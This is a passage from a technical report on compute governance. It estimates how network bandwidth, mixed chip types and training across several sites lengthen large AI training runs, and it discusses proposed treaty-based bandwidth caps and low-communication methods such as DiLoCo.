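| 400 Gbit/s | 2.0 seconds | 74 | 98 |
| 100 Gbit/s | 8.0 seconds | 96 | 170 |
| 25 Gbit/s | 32 seconds | 384 | 459 |

The slowest network is 128 times slower than the fastest, but it multiplies the duration of the run by only 5.2 to 6.2. If the gradient exchange fully overlaps with computation, a server needs only about 130 Gbit/s for the exchange to add no time. A verifier who knows only that a network is slower than usual therefore can't assume that the run takes proportionally longer.

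Smaller clusters can also tolerate slower networks. On 1,024 chips, the same model has only eight copies and each step takes 100 seconds of computing, while the gradient exchange over the 25 Gbit/s links still takes about 28 seconds. The run would take up to 28% longer, or no extra time if communication fully overlapped with computing. The ratio of communication to computing doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because a larger model needs proportionally more of both. It does depend on how many tokens each copy processes between exchanges. With a batch a quarter as large, the 1,024 chips would compute for 25 seconds and communicate for 28.

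In a sparse model, computing time depends on the active parameters, but the chips have to combine gradients for all the parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, so its gradient exchange is about 18 times as large relative to its computing as that of a dense model with the same batch and division over chips. Traffic between experts adds to this. A developer with a slow network would have good reason to train a dense model, even though it needs more operations.

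### Remedies and their price

Larger batches reduce the waiting because the chips exchange gradients fewer times. This works well up to the *critical batch size*, beyond which extra tokens in a batch add little. A gradient calculated from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction to move the parameters. More tokens reduce the noise, but once the estimate is good, reducing the noise further hardly helps.

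Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give an approximate formula from work by McCandlish and colleagues. A step with batch size *b* achieves 1/(1 + *b*ₖ/*b*) of the best possible improvement, where *b*ₖ is the critical batch size. So the number of steps needed is proportional to 1 + *b*ₖ/*b*, and the number of tokens to *b* + *b*ₖ. At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens.

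Suppose the developer with 25 Gbit/s links makes the batch four times as large, about 67 million tokens. If the critical batch size is much larger than that, the number of steps falls to a quarter and the run takes 96 days instead of 384, assuming full overlap. If the critical batch size is 16.8 million tokens, the number of steps falls by 37.5%, and the run takes 240 days and needs 2.5 times as many operations as with the original batch.

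The first case may be closer to current practice. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of about 63 million tokens, and Epoch AI mentions speculation that GPT-4 used 60 million. The critical batch size rises as a model improves, so a developer can increase the batch during a run. Researchers disagree about how fast the critical size grows with training compute. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline, it rises about 1.5-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, while DeepSeek's results imply about 2.1-fold.

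Another remedy is to let each copy train on its own for many steps before the copies combine their changes. On the slowest network in the table, exchanging every ten steps would reduce the average communication time to 3.2 seconds per step, which could overlap with computing. However, the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the final model worse for the same number of operations.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews tests of this approach. A model with 150 million parameters did about as well with 500 steps between exchanges as with ordinary training. One with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse with 125 steps and worse still with 500. Both are much smaller than frontier models. Developers have continued to work on the method, mainly for training across distant data centres, as in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard,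 2026).

Developers can also compress the data they send. Scher and Thiergart cite a method that compressed gradients 117-fold without harming performance, but only in fine-tuning. Compression also takes time. DeepSeek designed a compact number format for the traffic between experts but didn't use it, because encoding and decoding could have made the exchange take 50–100% longer.

A developer can also spread each copy of Llama over 512 chips instead of 128. Each chip then holds fewer parameters, which cuts the gradient exchange on the slowest network from 32 seconds to 8. But each copy processes four times as many tokens, so the time for traffic between groups of layers grows from 2.7 seconds to 11. The two transfers together take 19 seconds instead of 35, but this arrangement requires 64 groups of about two layers each, which makes it harder to keep all the chips busy.

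### The floor under any run's duration

Even unlimited chips with an excellent network could not finish a run instantly, because the steps have to happen in order, and so do the layers within each step. Epoch AI points out that a run therefore cannot be shorter than its number of batches times the minimum time per batch.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat each layer as two matrix multiplications in sequence, which the chips do once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. The minimum duration is therefore

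**4 × layers × latency × number of steps**

Latency here is the shortest time in which a chip can complete a multiplication and share the result, however small the task. One estimate is about 9 microseconds. At that latency, training Llama, with 126 layers and 930,000 steps, would take at least about 70 minutes. Epoch AI counts four multiplications per layer in each pass and assumes that sharing results takes longer, for a total of 110 microseconds per layer inside a server and 400 across many servers. With those totals, training Llama would take at least 3.6 to 13 hours.

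Both estimates are far below the 74 days Llama would take on 16,384 chips, so sequential steps don't limit training time in practice on a cluster of that size. Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumptions, the minimum training time is about half an hour for a run of 10^24 FLOP and 14 hours for one of 10^27. It rises with the square root of the run's size, because larger models need more steps and have more layers.

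Bandwidth limits training at a smaller scale than latency does. In their model of three-month runs on H100s, utilization drops noticeably above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for dense models, and latency makes runs above about 2 × 10^31 FLOP impossible. Adding chips still speeds up a run until latency becomes the bottleneck. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, for example, eight times as many chips might halve utilization and so finish the run four times as fast. Even a three-month run of 10^28 FLOP would need about 4 million H100s at 35% MFU and 90% goodput, far more than a covert cluster could plausibly have.

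### Limited links in practice

The H800 has full arithmetic speed but slower links. To comply with export rules, Nvidia cut the speed of the links inside each server from 900 GB per second to 400, counting both directions. DeepSeek's servers still had a 400 Gbit/s network link for every chip.

DeepSeek responded by not splitting individual layers across chips during training, which avoided the exchange that most needs fast links. It relied on pipeline and expert parallelism instead. It placed the model's 256 experts on eight servers, 32 to a server, and limited each token to experts on at most four of them. This limit reduced network traffic because the chips sent each token to a server only once, then passed it around over the faster internal links. DeepSeek also sent tokens to their experts in 8-bit numbers, which halved that part of the traffic.

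*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that, with these measures in place, communication tasks occupied up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip. Even so, DeepSeek reached a higher MFU than Nvidia did with the same model on H100s. Working around the restriction took a skilled team a lot of engineering, but the restriction apparently added little training time. DeepSeek didn't have slow links between servers, so its result is no reason to expect the same from a cluster that does.

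Meta's cluster for Llama is a milder example of slow links between servers. Chips within each group of 3,072 were connected at full speed, but the links between groups had a seventh of the capacity needed for all the chips to communicate at once. Meta arranged the work so that little traffic crossed between groups, and still got 41% MFU on 16,384 chips. That fits the table above, in which gradient exchange can tolerate a link several times slower than usual.

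Much slower links can greatly lengthen a training run. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) models the training of a trillion-parameter model in a data centre with 8,000 racks and on 8,000 satellites. The network doesn't limit training speed in the data centre, but on the satellites, low bandwidth reduces it by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

### Capping bandwidth by treaty

Some researchers propose creating this kind of bottleneck deliberately, so that chips can run finished models but not train large new ones together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two designs. In a "fixed set", which Kulp and colleagues proposed in 2024, each chip can communicate at high speed only with the other chips in a predefined pod. With an "adjustable cap", chips check each other's identity before exchanging data, and a regulator can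 change how many may connect. Neither design comes with an estimate of how much it would slow training. Both need a secure way to replace broken chips, which is especially hard with a fixed set.

Scher and Thiergart suggest pods of 128 chips with fast links inside but only 1 Mbit/s in each direction to the outside, to make large training runs take about 100 times as long. Existing data centres could install the necessary network equipment, and inspectors could check it in person and with cameras, without seeing the developer's code.

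The proposal relies on running a model taking much less communication than training it. A pod that answers questions with Llama 3.1 405B needs to receive about 85 kilobytes of text tokens per second. In ordinary training, it would have to send 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds and receive as much back, which is about 1.5 million times as much data per second in each direction. (This assumes a central server adds up the gradients. The formula for V gives twice as much because there the chips add them up themselves.) Slowing each exchange to 60 seconds without changing anything else would make training take about ten times as long.

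Scher and Thiergart set the cap much lower to allow for better training methods. They assume a developer could exchange 100 times less data, 100 times less often, so a pod would need to send only 8.12 GB every 620 seconds. At 1 Mbit/s, sending that much takes 18 hours, about 105 times the 620 seconds available. Pipeline parallelism between pods wouldn't avoid the cap. They calculate that a deep model split over 128 pods could process only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with a hundredfold allowance for compression and other improvements, compared with 2.6 million per second in Llama's training.

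However, the full hundredfold slowdown applies only to large clusters. A developer could always train inside one pod, so a cap can't multiply the duration by more than the number of pods. A stock of 1,000 H100s makes about eight pods. The example run of 10^24 FLOP would take 290 days on one pod, compared with 37 days on the whole stock. For small clusters, the size of the pod therefore matters more than the exact bandwidth between pods. Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities is much stricter, since it is far smaller than one of these pods.

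Pods still have to be big enough to run large models. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes giving each pod only the machines, memory, storage and outside bandwidth needed to serve models up to a fixed size. Its example is a model the size of Anthropic's Fable, which it estimates at 6 trillion parameters. Storing that many parameters in 8-bit numbers would take the memory of about 75 H100s, and answering requests would take more.

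Researchers disagree about how well caps would hold up as training methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that Google DeepMind's work on training with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth undermines the case for caps. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also treats training methods that exchange data less often as a threat to the core assumption behind caps. A hundredfold reduction in bandwidth would defeat a cap that was only slightly too slow for ordinary training. But Scher and Thiergart's cap already allows for a 10,000-fold reduction, and they expect gradients to keep needing enough more bandwidth than text for some cap to work, though regulators might have to lower it over time.

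They see a bigger problem if developers come to spend most of their training compute on generating text, for example to produce synthetic data. Caps designed to permit text generation wouldn't slow that work. Caps that depend on network equipment and inspections would also affect only declared data centres. A covert cluster would be capped only if the cap were built into the chips, as in the fixed-set proposal.

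## Mixing chip generations and makers

The duration formula uses one peak speed, P, for all N chips, but a stock built up over several years usually contains several types. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) give three reasons in *HetCCL*: data centres grow in stages, buyers don't want to depend on one maker's output, and cloud customers often can't rent enough identical servers at once. China as a whole has a mixed stock. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before US export controls, and Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025.

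H100-equivalents put a mixed stock of chips on one scale by adding up their peak speeds. The total overstates what the chips can do together in a single run, because each training step lasts until the last chip finishes.

### The slowest-chip rule

Suppose a step needs W operations. Chip *i* does *w*ᵢ of them at a useful speed *v*ᵢ, which is its peak speed times its own MFU. It finishes after *w*ᵢ/*v*ᵢ seconds, so

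**Step time = the largest *w*ᵢ/*v*ᵢ among all the chips**

If N chips split a step's W operations equally, each does W/N operations and the step takes W/(N × *v*ₘᵢₙ), where *v*ₘᵢₙ is the speed of the slowest chip. The step would take just as long if all N chips ran at that speed.

If each chip gets a share of the work proportional to its speed, all the chips finish together, in time W divided by the sum of their speeds. No other split is faster, because the chips can't do more operations per second than that sum.

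The table is for a run of 10^25 FLOP and a stock of 10,000 H100s and 20,000 A100s, or about 16,300 H100-equivalents in total. It assumes 35% MFU for both types and 90% goodput.

| Arrangement | Works like this many H100s | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 30,000 chips, equal shares | 9,500 | 39 |
| H100s only | 10,000 | 37 |
| All 30,000 chips, shares in proportion to speed | 16,300 | 23 |

An A100 has 0.32 times the speed of an H100. If every chip gets an equal share of the work, adding a single A100 to 10,000 H100s would stretch the run from 37 days to 118, and adding 20,000 A100s would make it two days longer than with the H100s alone. Under equal division, adding A100s shortens the run only if there are more than about 2.2 of them for every H100.

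Tests on small clusters show the same effect. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *HAPMoE*, trained sparse models on 16 to 32 chips, pairing Nvidia's H800, AMD's MI300X and Huawei's 910B. Dividing the work equally cut throughput by 15–44% compared with their balanced plan, but by only 4–7% on clusters with one type of chip.

### Ways of dividing the work

The most flexible method is to give each copy of the model a share of the batch proportional to its speed. In the example, suppose each copy runs on 128 chips of a single type and the batch has about 15,400 sequences, like DeepSeek-V3's. Each H100 copy would process 121 sequences per step and each A100 copy 38, a ratio within half a percent of the ratio of their speeds.

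Another method gives the faster chips more of the model's layers. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, put 17 of a model's 32 layers on Nvidia chips and 15 on slightly slower AMD ones. Layers are much coarser units than sequences. In a 13-billion-parameter model with five layers per group, an example from *ETH* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), moving one layer changes a group's work by 20%. However, this method needs little traffic between different types of chip, because they only have to pass results from one group of layers to the next.

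One remedy for a slow network is to let groups of chips train separately and merge their results occasionally. This also means a fast group doesn't have to wait for a slow one at every step. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies asynchronous training of this kind to clusters with different hardware.

In reinforcement learning, some chips can generate text while others update the model, which avoids mixing chips within a step. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) describes such a split with 24 H800s and 24 H20s. At rental prices, the H20 was 2.7 times as cost-efficient as the H800 at generating text, and the H800 was 3.1 times as cost-efficient at training.

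### What prevents perfect balance

Faster chips often don't have proportionally more memory. Yu and colleagues studied two versions of Huawei's 910B that have the same memory, although one is 20% faster. When existing planning software balanced the work by dividing up the layers of a 175-billion-parameter model, the slowest chip took up to 1.92 times as long per step as the fastest. Some chips had been given more layers than their memory could hold, so they had to repeat calculations instead of storing the results. Up to 32% of the computing power went unused.

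A chip with a higher peak speed can train a model more slowly if it has too little memory. In *H2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-billion-parameter model on four types of chip from different makers, labelled A to D. Chip D has the highest peak speed, 1.5 to 2 times that of an A100, but only 32 GB of memory. It processed 99.5 tokens per second, while chip B, which has a lower peak speed than an A100, processed 143.7. By the rule of six, chip D's MFU was only 10–13%. Dividing the work by peak speed would have given chip D far too much.

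Network links vary even more than memory. In Wang and colleagues' test cluster, one maker's servers had a single 100 Gbit/s link for 16 chips, while two other makers' servers had eight 400 Gbit/s links for 8 chips. When all the chips combine gradients, the slowest links limit how quickly they finish.

Older chips may also lack newer number formats. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so a run that uses the same format everywhere has to stay in 16-bit. If 8-bit training made the H100s a fifth faster, they could finish the example run without the A100s in 31 days. Adding the A100s would then save at most 8 days instead of 14.

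Chips from different makers also have communication libraries that don't work together. Nvidia's library, NCCL, can connect different generations of Nvidia chips, but not an Nvidia chip to an AMD one. General-purpose libraries can connect them, but they do it by copying data through each server's main memory, which is slow. Wang and colleagues wrote software that moves data directly between different makers' chips, but it combined gradients at no more than 71% of the slower maker's usual bandwidth.

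This loss matters less when computing takes up most of each step. In one of Tang and colleagues' tests on 1,408 chips, sending data through main memory made each step only 10% longer than sending it directly. But getting the software to work can take a lot of effort. Hu and colleagues report that training often hung during development, although they eventually got stable runs.

Different makers' chips also give slightly different numerical results, for example because they add numbers in a different order. Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of their four chip types. The training loss differed from the loss on an A100 by 0.4% to 1.2% on average. Yu and colleagues found differences of only about 0.1% between training setups on Huawei chips over 2,000 steps. These results are reassuring, but the Llama 3.1 405B run took roughly a million steps, and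 short tests can't rule out problems that build up slowly.

Finding a good division of the work is also difficult because there are many possible combinations. *Poseidon* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared plans from two existing programs with the best possible ones on 32 Huawei chips of two types. The worst plan took 1.91 times as long per step. The search takes little time compared with a long run. Fan and colleagues' planner takes less than a minute, and Tang and colleagues' took 12 seconds for 1,408 chips.

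### Measured efficiency on mixed clusters

The most useful baseline for a mixed cluster is the sum of the speeds that each type of chip reaches when it trains on its own. Many papers instead compare their software with other software for mixed clusters. Yu and colleagues, for example, report up to twice the speed of earlier systems on as many as 1,024 chips, but this comparison doesn't show how close their system came to the sum.

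Tang and colleagues do use the sum. They first measured each type on 256 chips, then combined three or four types in one run.

| Experiment | Chips | Parameters | Throughput as a share of the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tang and colleagues, three types | 768 | 100 billion | 109%, or 90% without enlarging the batch |
| Tang and colleagues, four types | 1,024 | 100 billion | 104%, or 77% without enlarging the batch |
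| Wang and colleagues, Nvidia and another maker | 4 servers | 8 billion | 80% |
| Wang and colleagues, Nvidia and another maker | 8 servers | 8 billion | At most 60% |
| Hu and colleagues, Nvidia and AMD | 16 | 7–8 billion | 98% to over 99% |

Results above 100% are possible because some chips did badly on their own. The early groups of layers in a pipeline need the most memory, so Tang and colleagues put the chips with the most memory there. Chips with less memory took the later groups, where they could avoid some of the repeated calculations that had slowed them when used alone. In a separate test with two types of chip, splitting the layers equally made each step 26% longer, although the two types were almost equally fast on their own.

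The lower figures for the same chips come from keeping the total batch at 2 million tokens, which gave each chip less to do per step. This would slow a uniform cluster too, so mixing doesn't account for the whole loss. Even 77% of the sum is far better than the 43% that the four-type cluster would reach with equal shares. That estimate uses the speeds Tang and colleagues measured and assumes every chip waits for the slowest.

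The shares for Wang and colleagues and for Hu and colleagues are calculated from the gains they report. The 60% figure assumes that doubling the number of servers would have doubled the speed of the uniform clusters, so the true share could be higher. Hu and colleagues had an easy case because their Nvidia and AMD chips differed by less than 10% in measured speed.

Two other studies found small losses. In *HARP* (2025), a mixed cluster with 93% of a uniform cluster's peak speed reached 82.7% of the uniform cluster's throughput, which is 89% of what the peak speeds would suggest. *Zorse* (2025) reports that each type of GPU was about as efficient in a mixed cluster as in a uniform one.

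*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) tested separate groups of Google's TPU chips from two generations. The slowest of the eight groups ran 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added 10% random variation. The chips did useful work 84% of the time when every group waited for all the others, and 100% of the time when the groups didn't have to wait.

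However, not waiting at all lowered the model's average score on vision tests from 37.6 to 25.7, because most merges included only one group. A short grace period, in which more groups could join a merge without holding up training, brought the score back to 37.0. The model had only 2 billion parameters and trained on 26 billion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 1/300,000 of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP run.

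### How far this is from frontier scale

The largest of these mixed clusters, used in another of Tang and colleagues' tests, had 2,432 chips. Each chip had a lower peak speed than an A100, so the cluster amounted to fewer than 800 H100-equivalents. The example stock is more than 20 times as large, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs.

Much larger runs on Chinese chips have taken place, but they provide little evidence about mixing chips. Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* describes a run on 8,192 chips, all Ascend 910Cs. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

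### A slowdown range

A competent team can reasonably expect a run to take 1.0 to 1.3 times as long as it would at the summed useful speeds of all the chips. The low end of this slowdown factor corresponds to Tang and colleagues' results with a larger batch, and the high end to their 77%. About 1.2 seems the best single guess. It is slightly worse than most of the measurements because a frontier-scale cluster would be harder to balance and nobody has published a test at that size. In the example, the run would take 23 to 30 days, with a best guess of 27. The factor applies to useful speeds, so each type of chip needs its own MFU.

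A less capable team could lose more speed by mixing chips, but it can always leave the slower ones out. In the example, the mixed cluster has to reach 61% of its summed speed to beat the H100s alone. If mixing would slow the run by more than a factor of about 1.6, to over 37 days, the team would do better to use only the H100s. The limit is much looser when no single type dominates the stock. With four types of equal total speed, using only one would make the run four times as long as it would be at the summed speed of all four.

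## Training across several sites

When a developer's chips are spread across several sites, the links between the sites affect how long a run takes. A few large sites connected by dedicated optical fibre can train a model in the usual way, with every chip contributing to every step. Many small sites on ordinary connections have to exchange data much less often, so they usually need more computation to train a model of the same quality.

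### A few large sites joined by fibre

Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov worked through an extreme case in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025). Their hypothetical cluster draws 10 gigawatts, enough for about 3.7 million GPUs, across 23 sites near gas power plants in the eastern United States. A 4,800 km ring of fibre joins the sites. The cluster would train a model with 72 trillion parameters in about 100 days, using 5 × 10^28 operations, 100 times as many as Grok 4 needed.

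The sites use data parallelism, so only gradients travel between them. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run has about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Sevilla and Troynikov wanted exchanging gradients to lengthen each step by at most 5%, or about 250 milliseconds.

The exchange takes about 220 milliseconds. Signals in fibre need about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a trip around the ring takes 24 milliseconds. At 16 bits each, the 72 trillion gradients come to 1.15 petabits (million billion bits), which take another 192 milliseconds to send at 6 petabits per second. The run would therefore take at most five days longer than at a single site.

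Distance therefore matters little, since the 24-millisecond delay adds up to 12 hours over 1.8 million steps. Distance would matter much more if the sites shared the work within each layer. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so each step would need about 500 exchanges, one after another. At 24 milliseconds each, the delay alone would add 12 seconds to the 6.2 seconds of computing in each step.

Bandwidth is the harder requirement. Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Most runs would need far less bandwidth. For Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s spread around the same ring, about 23 terabits per second would keep the exchange under 5% of the time each step takes.

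The 100-day estimate is optimistic for reasons that have little to do with the distance between sites. It assumes 30% utilization of the chips' 8-bit peak, while Nvidia's engineers got 18% with DeepSeek-V3 on the same type of chip. At 18%, the run would take 167 days. Failures are a bigger problem, because at Meta's rate of one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours, 3.7 million GPUs would have one every 49 seconds. Training would hardly progress if every failure stopped all the chips.

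Companies already train across buildings or sites on a smaller scale. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centres 1,000 km apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 among the models trained in more than one data centre, though the distances aren't public. An estimate of N based on satellite images of one site could therefore miss some of a run's chips.

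Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are pursuing networks that join clusters in different regions. In October 2026, WhiteFiber launched a commercial cluster that joins two data centres 83 km apart, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*.

WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), a page from WhiteFiber's storage supplier, lists a bandwidth of 136 terabits per second and a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds for this link. At the speed Epoch AI gives for signals in fibre, the round trip would take 0.83 milliseconds, so Epoch AI's estimate of delay seems about right. The bandwidth is several times what the Llama example needs.

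### Letting each site train alone

An ordinary connection is far too slow for this kind of training. Epoch AI calculates that sending the gradients of a model with just 560 million parameters over a business connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about a second.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a method that needs much less communication. (The name is short for "distributed low-communication".) Training proceeds in rounds:

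1. All sites start with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps, using its own share of the data.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones to find how much they changed.
4. The sites average their changes.
5. An "outer optimizer" treats this average as a gradient and uses it to update the shared model. It also carries over part of the previous updates, which is known as momentum.
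6. Every site receives the updated model, and the next round begins.

In DiLoCo's main test, eight groups of chips trained a 150-million-parameter model with H = 500, so they communicated 500 times less often than in ordinary training. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Ordinary training with the same data and computation reached 15.30, but it used batches eight times the normal size. Ordinary training with normal batches and eight times as many steps used the same computation and reached 14.72. The large batches may therefore explain why DiLoCo did better than the 15.30 run.

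The original method reduces the total traffic, but the sites still send all their changes at once and wait for the result. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) had the sites exchange changes to a few layers at a time while they kept training. They also compressed each number to 4 bits. In tests on models of up to 4 billion parameters, with two groups of chips, quality was similar to that of ordinary training. In simulations of a 100-billion-parameter model, chips could spend 95% of their time computing with links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, compared with about 300 gigabits per second for ordinary training.

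In the 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, the sites don't wait for each other. A central program merges the updates that have arrived, and a site that fails catches up later. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports results comparable to those of ordinary training for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters trained on eight groups of chips.

The same team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, so there was a failure every 26 seconds. Goodput was 88% with the team's method and 58% with ordinary training that could continue on the remaining chips. With 150,000 chips, the advantage was smaller, at 98% against 88%. Douillard reports that, in a real test, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization.

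### Waiting and extra computation

Rare synchronization affects the duration of a run in two ways. Chips may wait while the sites exchange their changes, so they compute for only a share *w* of the training time. The copies also drift apart between exchanges, so reaching the same quality can take *q* times as many operations. The formula becomes

**T = (q × C) / (N × P × U × w × G)**

Here U is the MFU within a site. An MFU averaged over the whole multi-site run already accounts for the waiting, so an estimate based on it should leave out *w*.

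The extra computation means a developer takes longer to reach a particular capability, but it doesn't delay crossing a compute threshold. A run reaches 10^24 FLOP after 10^24 operations even if the sites' changes combine badly, though the model will be worse than one trained at a single site with the same amount of computation.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on *q* in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They compared the loss, or prediction error, of DiLoCo at H = 30 with that of ordinary training on the same number of tokens.

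The paper's fit for ordinary training, in which loss is proportional to (parameters)^−0.0953, can be used to convert a difference in loss into operations. The number of tokens increased in proportion to the parameters, so the number of operations, C, grows with the square of the parameters, and loss is proportional to C^−0.048. By this fit, making up for a 1% higher loss takes about 23% more operations.

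| Sites | Loss compared with ordinary training, 35 million parameters | 2.4 billion parameters | 10 billion parameters | Extra operations at the largest size tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | +0.7% | −0.1% | −0.2% | None |
| 4 | +2.0% | +0.3% | +0.3% | About 6% |
| 8 | +3.9% | +1.1% | Not tested | About 25% |

Exchanging less often also tends to lower quality. In the original DiLoCo tests, perplexity was 2.9% higher when exchanging every 1,000 steps than when exchanging every 50. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports a small independent test with two groups of chips, where perplexity was 34.1 when exchanging at every step and 36.4 when exchanging every 512 steps. But the effect is noisy. With four groups, exchanging every 128 steps gave a slightly better result than exchanging at every step. According to Charles and colleagues,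 larger models seem to tolerate rare exchanges better.

### An example with four sites

Suppose Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B on the same 16,384 H100s, but split equally among four sites that could each send 100 gigabits per second to the others. Each site would send 2 × 3/4 × 405 billion × 2 bytes, or about 1,215 GB, per exchange, according to the earlier formula for gradient traffic. Each exchange would take 97 seconds, while computing a step would still take 6.2 seconds.

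With H = 30, the chips compute for 186 seconds between exchanges. If they then wait for each exchange to finish, *w* is 186/(186 + 97), or 66%. The table uses *q* = 1.06, from the four-site result at 10 billion parameters, and a single-site duration of 74 days.

| Arrangement | w | q | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One site | 100% | 1 | 74 |
| Four sites, exchange at every step | 6% | 1 | 1,230 |
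| Four sites, exchange every 30 steps, chips wait | 66% | 1.06 | 119 |
| Four sites, exchange every 30 steps, chips keep training | 100% | 1.06 | 78 |

Infrequent synchronization shortens the run from more than three years to between two and a half and four months. The least certain input is *q*, because Llama has 40 times as many parameters as the largest model in those tests. If *q* were 1.3, the runs in the last two rows would take 146 and 96 days.

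### The largest real runs

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest collaborative training run over the internet. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. An average of 17 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight B200s. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

In each round, the chips computed for 20 minutes and spent 70 seconds on the exchange, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. The participants kept the exchange this short on ordinary connections by compressing their changes more than 146-fold. Lidin and colleagues report 82.1% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier 10-billion-parameter model whose participants compressed their data much less.

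The batch size implies an MFU of 21–24% within each participant's cluster, similar to recent single-site runs. At that rate, the run would take about 80 days with 17 participants, not counting stoppages.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6% after about 1.8 times as many training operations. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B did worse, at 80.6% against 84.3%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the two models learned from different data, so the scores don't measure how much the method reduced quality.

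The run took about half of the 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues propose as a limit for new models. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 80 times as many operations as this run, and training GPT-6 Astra took about 2,000 times as many.

Runs on consumer hardware are smaller still. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. That took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which about 24 H100s at one site could do in the same time at 35% MFU and 90% goodput. The method splits the model's layers between contributors, so nobody has to hold a full copy.

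Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) finds that the compute used in decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Epoch AI still doubts that decentralized runs will reach the frontier this decade, mainly because volunteer networks would struggle to gather enough chips, which wouldn't be a problem for a developer that already had them.

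### Disagreement about larger runs

The tests so far suggest that *q* falls as models grow and rises with the number of sites. It is unclear how these trends combine at frontier scale.

Charles and colleagues predicted that DiLoCo across two sites would do better than ordinary training above several billion parameters, and then confirmed it at 4 and 10 billion. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper argues that the method compares best with ordinary training in large runs, where it is also most useful.

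The results for four sites are less encouraging. According to the fitted curves, training across four sites should have matched ordinary training at 4 billion parameters and had about 0.4% lower loss at 10 billion. In the tests, its loss was 0.2% higher at 4 billion and 0.3% higher at 10 billion. These differences are small, but the penalty didn't shrink as predicted.

There is less evidence about training across many sites, and it appears to be less efficient than training across a few. Epoch AI estimates from the same data that eight sites need 1.5 times as much computation as one, and that a naive extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a factor of 6. In the original DiLoCo tests, going from 8 groups of chips to 64, the most tested, used eight times as much computation but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. That model had just 150 million parameters, and larger ones would probably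 benefit more from the extra groups.

The techniques also don't always work separately. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with only one part of Streaming DiLoCo, the overlap of communication and computing. Training became unstable and failed within about 900 steps, probably because exchanging the model in parts, which the test left out, is important for stability.

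These uncertainties matter for governance because many proposed rules assume that large training runs need large, easily found data centres. Kryś and colleagues warn that low-communication training could make runs harder to detect and shut down, and could spread advanced capabilities to more developers. They also note that such training doesn't reduce the computation a model needs, so controls on chips remain useful. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models runs of up to two years and finds that using many sites greatly reduces efficiency, but large runs remain feasible.

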